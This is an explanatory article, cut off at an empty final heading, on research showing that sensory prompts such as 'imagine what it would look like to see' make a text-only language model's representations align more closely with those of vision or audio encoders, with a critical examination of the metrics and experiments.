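# "Words That Make Language Models Perceive": Phillip Isola's Work on Prompting Text Models Toward Visual Representations

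## The hypothesis behind the experiment and how similarity between models is measured

*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), by Sophie L. Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung of MIT, reports that a short instruction can bring the internal activity of a text-only language model closer to that of a model trained only on images. The instruction asks the language model to imagine seeing what a caption describes. Asking it to imagine hearing what the caption describes can likewise bring its activity closer to that of a model trained only on sound. The work builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Isola and Cheung proposed it in 2024 with Minyoung Huh and Tongzhou Wang.

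Sophie Wang was an undergraduate in Isola's group at the time, and the paper was Wang's project in an MIT undergraduate research programme, according to MIT SuperUROP's *Sophie L. Wang*. Isola is an associate professor who works on computer vision and machine learning. He groups both papers under "representational universals", the question of how far models with different training data learn similar representations. Cheung works at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

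### Comparing vectors from different models

When a language model processes a caption or a vision model processes a photograph, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the activations of its artificial neurons. Researchers treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. An encoder is a model that turns an image, a sound or a text into such a vector, and a model's representation of a set of inputs is the set of vectors it assigns to them. Within one model, a vector's direction carries information about the input. For example, the vector for "dog" is closer to those for "pet" and "furry" than to the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the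 same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

That comparison makes no sense between vectors from two different models. DINOv2-Base, the vision encoder in the 2025 experiments, produces 768 numbers per image, while a language model may produce several thousand per caption. Even if the lengths matched, the comparison would fail because training doesn't make the fortieth number in one model correspond to the fortieth in another. Rotating all of a model's vectors together can change every number while preserving the angles between the vectors.

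Researchers therefore compare the angles. They compute how similar each pair of inputs is inside one model, do the same inside the other, and check whether the two tables of similarities agree. Such a table is called a kernel, and representational alignment is the degree to which two kernels agree. (It is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta as "measuring the similarity of similarities". A vision model and a language model cannot take the same inputs, so researchers use captioned photographs. They give the photograph to one model and its caption to the other, and treat the two resulting vectors as representing the same item.

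### The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score

There are many ways to compare two kernels. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared them by nearest neighbours, and Wang and colleagues kept that measure. Take n captioned photographs. For item i, let V(i) be the k other items whose photographs lie closest to it in the vision model, and let L(i) be the k other items whose captions lie closest to it in the language model. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or alignment score, is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

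$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V(i)\cap L(i)|}{k}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of items in the overlap. A score of 1 means every item has the same k neighbours in both models, and 0 means no item has any neighbours in common between them. Neither the order of the neighbours within the top k nor their distance from the item affects the score.

An invented example with k = 2 illustrates the arithmetic. It uses five photographs: a beagle on a beach, a wolf in snow, a cat on a sofa, a surfer on a beach, and an empty sofa in a shop.

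| Item | Two nearest photographs (vision model) | Two nearest captions (language model) | Shared | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beagle | wolf, surfer | wolf, cat | wolf | 0.5 |
| Wolf | beagle, cat | beagle, cat | beagle, cat | 1 |
| Cat | sofa, beagle | beagle, wolf | beagle | 0.5 |
| Surfer | beagle, wolf | beagle, wolf | beagle, wolf | 1 |
| Sofa | cat, beagle | cat, surfer | cat | 0.5 |

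The vision model places the beagle near the surfer because of the beach, while the language model places it near the other animals. The five shares add up to 3.5, so the score, which is their average, is 0.7.

That is not a high score, because each item's two nearest neighbours come from only four candidates, so random choices would overlap by half on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 2/4, or 0.5.

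The experiments use k = 10 and about a thousand items. With 1,024 items, the chance score is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, which is roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items. A score of 0.14 means that an average item shares about 1.4 of its ten neighbours, some fourteen times the chance level. Real scores fall in this region. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured 0.135 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 Wikipedia items. Such scores are far above chance but far below 1, and much of the argument over the hypothesis is about which of these facts matters.

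Huh and colleagues switched to comparing neighbours after finding only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type, with centered kernel alignment, a standard measure that uses the similarities between all pairs of items. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be worth matching. That is reasonable, but two models can score well on neighbours and still arrange the whole collection quite differently.

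### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In the AI version, the training data are the shadows and the models are the prisoners. Huh and colleagues conjectured that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning a representation of the joint probability of the events that produce the data. A photograph and a sentence about it both reflect the same event, so a model that learns enough from either images or text should learn the structure common to both.

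Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that must handle more tasks have less room to differ. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text already amounts to a great many tasks. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to get close to it, whereas small ones arrive at different approximations. But a large network could also reach the same outputs in its own needlessly complicated way. The third reason, a bias toward simplicity, is meant to address this possibility. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues hypothesise that this tendency strengthens with network size.

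These are arguments for convergence on something. For the claim that the something is a model of reality, Huh and colleagues worked out an idealised case. They considered contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the inner product of two vectors in such a learner equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

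$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The PMI of a and b is large when they occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event yields exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. The PMI values are therefore equal, and so are the kernels of a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only sentences.

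Huh and colleagues used colour as a small real-world check. They made one map of colours from how often pixel colours occur near each other in images, and others from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. The maps roughly matched each other and the layout of colours in human perception.

The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption, and ordinary captions break it. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and many captions suit the same picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no obvious picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest that alignment rises only up to a cap, which depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did raise the alignment scores.

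Agreement between models trained on the same data would be poor evidence for the hypothesis, since strong models might have picked up the same quirks of the dataset. This explanation is harder to apply when an image model agrees with a text model. Huh therefore ran five vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and 11 language models on the captions, using 1,024 pairs and k = 10. He represented each picture by the vision model's vector for the whole image, and each caption by the average of the language model's vectors for its tokens, which are words and word fragments. Nobody knew which layers would show the similarity, so he scored the pairs of layers and kept the highest score.

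The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More capable vision models also aligned better with the language models. As expected, CLIP, an image model trained on captions as well as pictures, scored higher than the models trained on pictures alone. These findings date from 2024, and Koepke and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues have since disputed how far the trend holds.

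The highest score was about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences between the models.

In the 2024 work, they also tried a prompt that told the language model the caption belonged to an image and ended with an unfinished sentence about what the image showed. They took the vector of the last token without letting the model write anything. The trends were similar to those from plain averaging, but the scores were slightly lower, so prompting remained a minor part of that work, though it looks more important in hindsight.

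### Shadows, museums and dictionaries

Isola explained the result to Quanta Magazine in January 2026 with Plato's image of shadows. In his view, models of text and models of pictures come to agree because they are "both shadows of the same world". In *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, a profile by his department, MIT EECS, he described language, images and sound as different shadows from which one can infer an underlying causal reality. He finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he told Quanta, adding that cataloguing disagreements somehow explains less.

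Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has advised three of the four people behind the hypothesis, and Isola was once a postdoctoral researcher with him. "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about," Efros told Quanta. He objects that the pictures and texts in the Wikipedia dataset contain very similar information by design, while most of what we meet in the world has features that are hard to translate. He pointed out that people still visit art museums when they could read the catalogue. His objection is related to the one-to-one assumption, since the test used data on which the hypothesis should do well. Isola accepts that no single paper can settle the matter. Efros later co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, and Wang and colleagues thank him in the 2025 paper for the idea of displaying items' nearest neighbours.

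Wang and colleagues connect their experiment to the symbol-grounding problem, the question of how words can mean anything to a system that has never perceived what they stand for. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. A text-only language model seems to be in a similar position. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning, whereas Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to one another, which can be learned from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, focus on reference, the link between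 an internal state and a thing in the world, and argue that some language models can have that link without images or a body. Wang and colleagues start from a relational view close to Piantadosi and Hill's. If captions resemble one another in the language model as the photographs do in a vision encoder, they count the language model's representation as closer to a visually grounded one. Harnad could reply that a dictionary is also full of relations. An alignment score can measure whether a model has the visual world's pattern of resemblances, which is a narrower question than whether its words refer to anything.

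The 2024 experiment treated alignment as a property of a trained model, one that increases with scale. Wang and colleagues asked whether a prompt could raise alignment in a text-only model without further training.

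## The main experiment: asking a text model to imagine seeing or hearing

Wang and colleagues put a short instruction in front of each caption in a dataset and had a language model continue the text for 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Only the instruction varied between conditions. They averaged the model's activations over those tokens and all its layers to get one vector per caption. Then they checked how many of a caption's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of the matching photograph or sound clip, as measured with an encoder that had never processed text.

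The encoder was DINOv2 for photographs and BEATs for sounds. BEATs learned without captions from AudioSet, a large collection of natural sounds. The language models were six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, all trained only on text, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The main results come from the largest, Qwen3-32B.

The experiment uses four datasets. WiT consists of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, as in the 2024 test of the hypothesis. DCI (Densely Captioned Images) has 1,024 pictures with summaries of very detailed descriptions. AudioCaps and Clotho have 975 captioned sound clips each. Many of the Wikipedia captions are useless as descriptions, which limits how high the scores can go. Examples from *wit 1024*, a public set of WiT captions, include "Shaw in 2012", "Hamburg branch" and "Logo for station".

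### The prompts

| Condition | Prompt |
| --- | --- |
| No cue | Imagine: {caption} |
| HEAR | Imagine what it would sound like to hear: {caption} |
| SEE | Imagine what it would look like to see: {caption} |

The no-cue baseline also appears to contain the word "imagine". *wit 1024* lists every caption in both the no-cue and the SEE form, and *Summary*, an AI-generated summary of the paper that the GitHub user thehunmonkgroup posted in 2025, gives the same baseline. Some of Qwen3's no-cue continuations also begin by restating a request to imagine something.

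Wang and colleagues describe the cue as a single sensory word, but the SEE prompt is seven words longer than the baseline. SEE and HEAR differ in only two words, so comparing those two is the cleaner test. The baseline may also encourage visual representations, since "imagine" suggests a mental image. That would make the gain from SEE look smaller than it is and the gain from HEAR look larger.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ten verbs, among them "describe", "explain" and "consider". The overall pattern held, and "describe" could produce higher alignment than "imagine". They tried only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the best wording is unknown.

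### Reading a caption and continuing it

The experiment compares two ways of getting a vector from a language model. Let L be the number of layers, t the position of the last token of the prompt and caption, T the number of tokens the model then writes, and h the activations at layer ℓ for token i. Averaging over the layers gives one vector for each token:

$$\bar h_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}h_i^{(\ell)}$$

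The single-pass embedding and the generative representation are then averages over tokens:

$$z_e=\frac{\bar h_0+\dots+\bar h_t}{t+1}\qquad\qquad z_g=\frac{\bar h_t+\dots+\bar h_{t+T}}{T+1}$$

The first vector averages activations over the text the model reads, and the second over the text it writes. The paper prints slightly different divisors, but this doesn't affect the cosine between two vectors, which ignores their length. Because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it processes next, the activations behind the second vector depend on the prompt, the caption and everything the model has written so far.

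Continuing the caption raised alignment with the sensory encoders even without a sensory cue. The same three researchers measured the gap between reading a caption and continuing it in a follow-up, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026). They used Qwen3-14B with the SEE prompt on WiT and took activations from the final layer only. An average caption shared about 1.2 of its ten nearest neighbours with its picture when the vector came from the text the model wrote, compared with about 0.8 when it came from the caption and about 0.1 by chance. Centered kernel alignment shows a wider gap, with 0.410 for the written text and 0.184 for the prompt. The ranking is firmer than the absolute scores. Elsewhere in the follow-up, the neighbour score for the written text is 0.154, or 1.5 shared neighbours, presumably because the researchers processed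 the vectors differently.

The follow-up contains good evidence that averaging over 128 tokens does more than remove noise. Averaging over the tokens of the prompt did no better than taking one of its last tokens, so averaging alone doesn't help. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the pictures so that captions no longer matched them, alignment fell to the level expected of unrelated representations. The best single generated token scored 0.091 on the neighbour measure, against 0.154 for the average of all the tokens, so the relevant information is apparently spread over the continuation.

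The continuation may be adding ordinary knowledge. For the WiT caption "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down", Qwen3-14B's continuation places the station in Dublin and suggests that it was gas-fired, neither of which is in the caption. That would fit the 2024 finding about longer captions, since the model is in effect writing itself a longer caption. Wang and colleagues argue that single-pass tests like the one from 2024 underestimate the similarity. That seems right about the similarity a model can show when it writes, but it doesn't mean that the 2024 scores were inaccurate measures of how models encode the captions they read.

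### What the sensory cues change

When Qwen3-32B wrote 128 tokens, the SEE cue raised its alignment with DINOv2 on WiT, compared with no cue, and lowered its alignment with BEATs on AudioCaps. The HEAR cue did the reverse. These opposite effects are the paper's central result. If the cues had merely made the model write better or more detailed text, each should have raised both scores.

The differences are unlikely to be due to random sampling. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same caption give different texts. In the follow-up, the neighbour score typically varied by only about 0.002 across five runs.

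With single-pass embeddings, by contrast, adding either cue lowered alignment compared with the no-cue prompt, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises during writing. The drop may have another cause, however. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so the activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. Because the cue comes before the caption, the activations at the cue's tokens are the same for every caption. Including them in the average adds the same component to every embedding, which blurs the differences between captions, especially when the cue is long or the captions are short. The follow-up similarly notes that averaging over a prompt can dilute information. Averaging over the caption's tokens alone would be a fairer test of whether reading the cue changes how the model processes the caption.

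### Fried rice, beetles and a map of Mars

One WiT caption describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in a pouch of omelette, and lists the countries where people eat it. Without a cue, Qwen3-32B wrote mostly about the dish's origin and its popularity in nearby countries. The caption's nearest neighbours included a Thai dish called yam thale, but also a species of skink from Sri Lanka and the Korean–Chinese Cultural Center in Incheon. These items are all linked to Asia, which is of little use for predicting what a photograph looks like.

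With the SEE cue, the model wrote about the rice, the omelette, the sauce and toppings such as shrimp. The neighbours were now other dishes, such as blinchiki (filled pancakes) with cheese and blackberries, and spaghetti with pulled pork. DINOv2 also places the fried rice photograph near other photographs of food, so the overlap rose.

The same thing happened with *Nomius pygmaeus*, a beetle known for its smell. Its caption is mostly about a village that had to evacuate because of the odour, with little about what the insect looks like. Without a cue, the model paraphrased the caption, and the neighbours included a skink, a buttercup and an abbey in Lancashire. With SEE, it described a small, dark beetle with a hard exoskeleton, and the neighbours included a hoverfly, a spider and a winged ant.

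Wang and colleagues chose the fried rice because its caption was among those that gained most, so it shows how the cue can work but not how often it does. They also printed failures, including the caption "MOLA map of Suess". Without a cue, the continuation correctly described MOLA as a laser altimeter that mapped Mars, and the neighbours included other images of the planet. With SEE, the continuation contained speculation about Narnia, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and Dr. Seuss, and the overlap fell. In another failure, the name of a Czech village had lost its accented letters, leaving "ntice". The no-cue continuation was still about Czech geography, and the neighbours included flags and coats of arms. With SEE, the 128-token continuation was about whether "ntice" was a misspelling of "notice".

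In both failures the model lacked the knowledge to describe the picture. It guessed when the prompt requested visual detail, while a plainer request kept it to the few facts it had. Chance may also have played a part, since even the no-cue continuation about Mars was starting to express doubt about the name "Suess" when it reached the token limit.

### Longer continuations

Alignment with both encoders rose as Qwen3 wrote more, up to 256 tokens. At 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the request. Even at 128 tokens, most of the text was deliberation that Qwen3 produces before it answers ("Let me break this down") rather than a finished description.

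Alignment could fall again at 512 tokens, and Wang and colleagues suspect that long continuations drift from the caption. For example, their 512-token SEE continuation for a caption about a baseball batter, catcher and umpire ends with deliberations about camera angles, wide shots and close-ups. The decline is probably not a general rule, because alignment kept improving up to 512 tokens in the follow-up, which used different settings and several other models.

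The results at 256 tokens complicate the crossing pattern, because either cue gave Qwen3-32B higher alignment with both encoders than no cue did. Asking the model to imagine hearing a scene made its vectors more like an image model's, whereas the same request had made them less so at 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute this to structure that the senses share. For example, barking goes with dogs, and dogs have a typical appearance. Another possible explanation is that any request for concrete detail keeps the model writing about the scene rather than geography or word origins.

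So part of the gain at 256 tokens comes from asking for sensory detail of any kind. The evidence for an effect specific to one sense is the difference between the SEE and HEAR prompts, which at 128 tokens was in the expected direction for both pictures and sounds.

### Larger models

With 128 tokens and the matching cue, larger Qwen3 models aligned better with both encoders. Their SEE and HEAR vectors also lay further apart. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the average vector of all SEE continuations and the average of all HEAR continuations, and drew an axis from one average to the other:

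$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{SEE}}-\mu_{\text{HEAR}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{SEE}}-\mu_{\text{HEAR}}\rVert}$$

They then computed each continuation's position along the axis by taking the inner product of its vector with v. Cohen's d is the distance between the two groups' average positions, divided by the spread within the groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen SEE continuation lies further towards the SEE end than a randomly chosen HEAR continuation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

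| Model | Cohen's d, WiT | Cohen's d, AudioCaps | AUROC, WiT | AUROC, AudioCaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.95 | 3.14 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.13 | 3.10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.34 | 4.11 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.65 | 4.52 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

These separations are large, but the method inflates them. Wang and colleagues computed the axis from the same continuations they then placed on it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the averages of two groups always differ somewhat by chance, and an axis drawn between those averages will separate the groups even if there is no real difference between them. If the vectors were pure noise, with 1,024 items per group and 5,000 independent dimensions, the expected Cohen's d would be about √(2 × 5,000/1,024), or 3.1, which is higher than any of the WiT figures. It would also grow with the number of dimensions,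 and larger models tend to have more.

Real activations are far from independent noise, and the two groups share the same captions, so the true inflation is probably much smaller. Computing the axis on half of the captions and measuring separation on the other half would show how large it is.

Even a real separation would be unsurprising. The SEE continuations tend to begin by restating a request about what something looks like, and the HEAR continuations by restating one about what it sounds like, so their average vectors should differ. The rise in alignment with the encoders is better evidence that larger models respond usefully to the cues.

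In most model sizes, the no-cue continuations were closer to the SEE continuations than to the HEAR ones, even for AudioCaps, whose captions describe sounds. This remained true when "describe" replaced "imagine" in the prompt, though the no-cue continuations then fell more evenly between the two groups on the SEE–HEAR axis. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models treat text as visual by default. They also conclude that this tendency weakens with model size, but regard that finding as preliminary.

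### Other encoders, language models and layers

Wang and colleagues found similar trends with three more vision encoders, four more audio encoders, Meta's Llama 3 models and Microsoft's Phi-4, so the pattern doesn't depend on DINOv2, BEATs or Qwen3. Encoders trained on language as well as pictures or sounds, such as CLIP and its audio counterpart CLAP, aligned best with the language models.

Alignment was lower overall with sound encoders than with vision encoders. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because BEATs captures acoustic detail such as rhythm and timbre, which ordinary captions rarely describe, while DINOv2 captures objects and scenes, which captions name. A version of BEATs trained further on AudioSet's labels aligned much better, which fits this explanation.

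They also found that the cues had the same effect across the layers, which suggests that a cue to "see" does more than make visual words more likely at the last layer, where the model chooses its next word. Averaging over all layers often gave higher alignment than any single layer. In the follow-up, the average only matched the best layer, and the late layers did well on their own.

### Why a cue might work

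Text rarely makes explicit what kind of evidence lay behind it. A sentence about a baseball game could come from someone who watched it, heard it on the radio or read the score. Wang and colleagues propose that a language model implicitly keeps these possibilities open and that a sensory cue settles the question. They give the idea in words, but it has a simple mathematical form. If c is the caption, y the continuation and m the kind of evidence, then

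$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_m P(m\mid c)\,P(y\mid c,m)$$

Without a cue, the model draws its continuation from a mixture of visual, auditory and other kinds of continuations. The SEE cue shifts the weight to the visual part of the mixture, and the HEAR cue shifts it to the auditory part. Continuations without a cue lean visual, which would mean that the visual part has the most weight to begin with.

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Qwen3 was also trained to follow instructions, and a model that follows instructions will write about appearances when asked to, without needing a hidden estimate of where the caption came from. One of the paper's own checks supports this alternative. Alignment was much lower when Wang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a statement along the lines of "they imagined seeing", even though the statement also contains a word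 for seeing and should also count as evidence that the text is visual.

The two accounts are compatible, since the model could shift the weights by following the instruction. But if following instructions is enough, the cue affects alignment only through the text the model writes, so rewriting that text should change the alignment even when the prompt stays the same.

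## What in the generated text matters, and whether it helps on visual tasks

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B remove the sensory language from its own continuations. They also had it turn descriptions of sights into descriptions of sounds, and vice versa. Both edits changed the alignment scores, but they also changed parts of the text other than the sensory words.

### Editing the text

Wang and colleagues asked the model to rewrite 256-token continuations, replacing anything related to sight, sound, smell, touch or taste with neutral wording while preserving the events. Alignment with both the vision encoder and the sound encoder fell, and they conclude that the gain depends on sensory language.

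The paper's printed example suggests that alignment may drop because the neutral version loses specific content of any kind, not only sensory words. The original SEE continuation describes a batter at home plate, an umpire, and a catcher in a helmet, chest protector and knee pads. In the neutral version, the catcher is "another individual", home plate is "a designated area" and the catcher's gear is "protective equipment". "Catcher" and "home plate" are plain facts about the scene, not sensory words, and DINOv2 groups photographs largely by such objects. The neutral version of the HEAR continuation keeps the batter, catcher, umpire and plate, so the edit doesn't remove the same things each time. A rewrite that kept the sensory words and made other details equally vague would help separate the two explanations.

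Wang and colleagues also tested whether visual vocabulary is enough by itself. They drew ten random visual attributes from a list of 45,092 that people had used to describe objects in photographs, and added them to each WiT caption. Alignment fell, and it fell further when the ten attributes replaced the caption, as expected, because random attributes carry no information about the picture. They conclude that the details have to suit the scene.

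This rules out the simplest explanation, that any visual words raise the score. But ten random words would probably blur a caption's vector whether or not they were visual, so a test with random non-visual words would have been a useful comparison. The null prompts in the paper's appendix don't provide this comparison, because they replace the instruction with a random sentence from the DCI captions, which describes some other picture.

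A language model's invented details can also come from what it knows about a category. In the SEE continuation about the stinking beetle, Qwen3 wrote that "since it's a beetle, I can assume it has an exoskeleton". That guess moves the caption closer to those of other insects, whatever the photograph shows. So details that suit the scene can raise alignment even when they aren't true of the particular picture. The guesses about the misspelt Czech flag and the map of Mars didn't suit the scene, which is probably why the cue backfired there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sensory prompts may encourage invented details, which is a problem wherever accuracy matters.

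In the most informative edit, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite 128-token SEE continuations for hearing and HEAR continuations for sight. The rewritten SEE text aligned better with the sound encoders and worse with the vision encoders, and the rewritten HEAR text did the opposite. In the baseball example, the rewrite for hearing contains rustling grass, creaking leather and the clink of the catcher's mask. The rewrite for sight contains a tight grip on the bat and a crouching catcher with his eyes on the umpire, which is a mistake, because a catcher has his back to the umpire and watches the pitcher. Rewriting for sight restored alignment with the vision encoders even where the HEAR text had dropped visual detail, so the model could fill in what a scene looks like from a description of its sounds.

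What the model writes after the original cue can therefore reverse the result. However, the request to rewrite for another sense is itself a sensory prompt, so the experiment changed both the text and the instruction. A cleaner test would give the finished text, without any instruction, to a fresh copy of the model and measure alignment from that single reading. If the SEE text kept its advantage, the effect would come from the description. "Describe" can raise alignment more than "imagine", which already suggests this.

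### Questions about unseen pictures

If the SEE cue gives a model a better representation of a picture, it might also help the model answer questions about it. Wang and colleagues tested this with MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, leaving out the questions that require reading text in the image. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, wrote a caption for each image, with instructions to describe only what was visible and not to interpret it. Qwen3-14B then answered the questions from the captions alone.

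The score rose from 64.78 without a cue to 67.14 with the SEE cue, on 2,334 questions. If these are plain percentages, as the arithmetic suggests, the number of correct answers rose from 1,512 to 1,567. Had the two prompts faced separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.648\times0.352+0.671\times0.329}{2334}}\approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points, and a gain of 2.4 points would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. But both prompts faced the same questions, which calls for a paired test such as McNemar's. That test uses only the questions on which the two prompts led to different results. If b answers changed from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, then

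$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{55}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This exceeds 1.96, the 5% threshold, if fewer than about 790 answers (a third of the total) changed, which seems likely when one model processes the same captions twice. Wang and colleagues are probably right to call the gain significant, though they don't name a test or report b and c.

It is less clear that the gain has much to do with seeing. The published percentages and the sizes of MME's categories give the following counts.

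| Subject of the questions | Questions | Correct without cue | Correct with SEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film posters | 294 | 206 | 232 |
| Existence, number, position and colour of objects | 240 | 173 | 181 |
| Artworks, celebrities, landmarks and scenes | 1,540 | 910 | 930 |
| Common sense, arithmetic, translation and code | 260 | 223 | 224 |

Questions about film posters make up an eighth of the total but account for almost half of the gain. Many of them are about facts such as who directed the film, which a mental picture can't supply. On the most directly visual questions, about what objects are present and where, the SEE prompt produced only eight more correct answers. On questions about position, correct answers rose from 31 to 33 out of 60, close to chance under either prompt.

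The wording of the prompts may explain this. The no-cue prompt told the model to answer "by using the CAPTION". The SEE prompt replaced that phrase with a request to imagine what it looks like to see the caption. This added a visual cue but also removed the instruction to use the caption, which left the model freer to draw on what it learned in training.

That is what happens in the one example Wang and colleagues print. The caption describes people skating on a frozen river, with horses, carriages and a cloudy sky, and the question is whether the artwork is a painting. Without the cue, the model reasons that the caption doesn't mention a painting and answers no. With it, the model recalls a winter landscape by the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp and correctly answers yes. This looks much more like recall than the visual imagination Wang and colleagues describe. Testing a prompt that told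 the model to use the caption and anything else it knows, without mentioning seeing, would show how much of the gain depends on the visual cue.

In another test, Qwen3-32B wrote one sentence about how the scene in a caption would look (SEE) or sound (HEAR), and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from that sentence. Wang and colleagues compared each picture with the original photograph using DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look to people. The pictures made from SEE sentences matched the photographs more closely than those made from HEAR sentences.

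This result was almost inevitable. For example, one caption describes a blue and white fishing boat with two white masts, a green pickup truck beside it and a dock of coloured concrete blocks. The SEE sentence repeats nearly all of this, while the HEAR sentence describes creaking ropes, waves and seagulls and leaves out the masts, the truck and the blocks. The test shows that an image generator draws a scene worse from a sentence about its sounds. It doesn't show whether the SEE cue adds anything, which would require a comparison with a neutral prompt or with the caption itself.

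### What models know about the senses

Other researchers have asked text models about sensory experience directly, with less encouraging results. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with existing human ratings. Some ratings had no direct link to the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were about how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body.

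For each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of rating | Text-only models (GPT-3.5, PaLM) | Models also trained on images (GPT-4, Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not sensory or motor | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
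| Actions | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All six successes in the lower two rows belong to GPT-4. Xu and colleagues link this to its training on images, since GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on ratings that correlate with vision in people. They acknowledge that the effect of images is hard to isolate in commercial models because their makers disclose little. GPT-4 also came close to human agreement on taste, where GPT-3.5 had been far off. Images can't have taught it much about taste, so part of the improvement probably has other causes.

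Wang and colleagues reply that a weak sensory representation doesn't rule out a better one that the right prompt could bring out. They cite Ellie Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), which argues that a lack of direct contact with the world doesn't automatically disqualify language models as models of the human mind. The reply is fair, but it can't rest on the sensory cue alone. Xu and colleagues' questions were already full of sensory cues, because they asked to what extent people experience each word by seeing, hearing and so on. But their models had no room to write, since they gave only ratings for long lists of words. An easy test would be to have a text-only model describe a flower at length before rating the word "flower". If Wang and colleagues are right, its ratings should then be closer to people's.

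Two studies from 2026 support the weaker claim that text-only models contain sensory information. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict people's sensory and motor ratings of words from the vectors that three older text-only models assign to them. On words it hadn't seen in training, its average squared error was about 0.016, on ratings scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. So vectors learned from text alone contain a good deal of sensory information, though the network needed tens of thousands of human ratings to learn to extract it.

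Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings. The correlation between the model's and people's judgments of which words have similar sensory and motor profiles rose from 0.192 to 0.724 for English words. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English correlation, to 0.577, so the model learned more than a list of answers. But training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely improved the ratings. Before the extra training, the model's visual ratings correlated with people's at −0.08 even though GPT-4o-mini can process images, so training on pictures evidently doesn't guarantee good answers about what people see.

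Newer models don't close the gap on every task either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. It found a large and consistent difference between how the models and people ground those concepts.

### Working with imagined shapes

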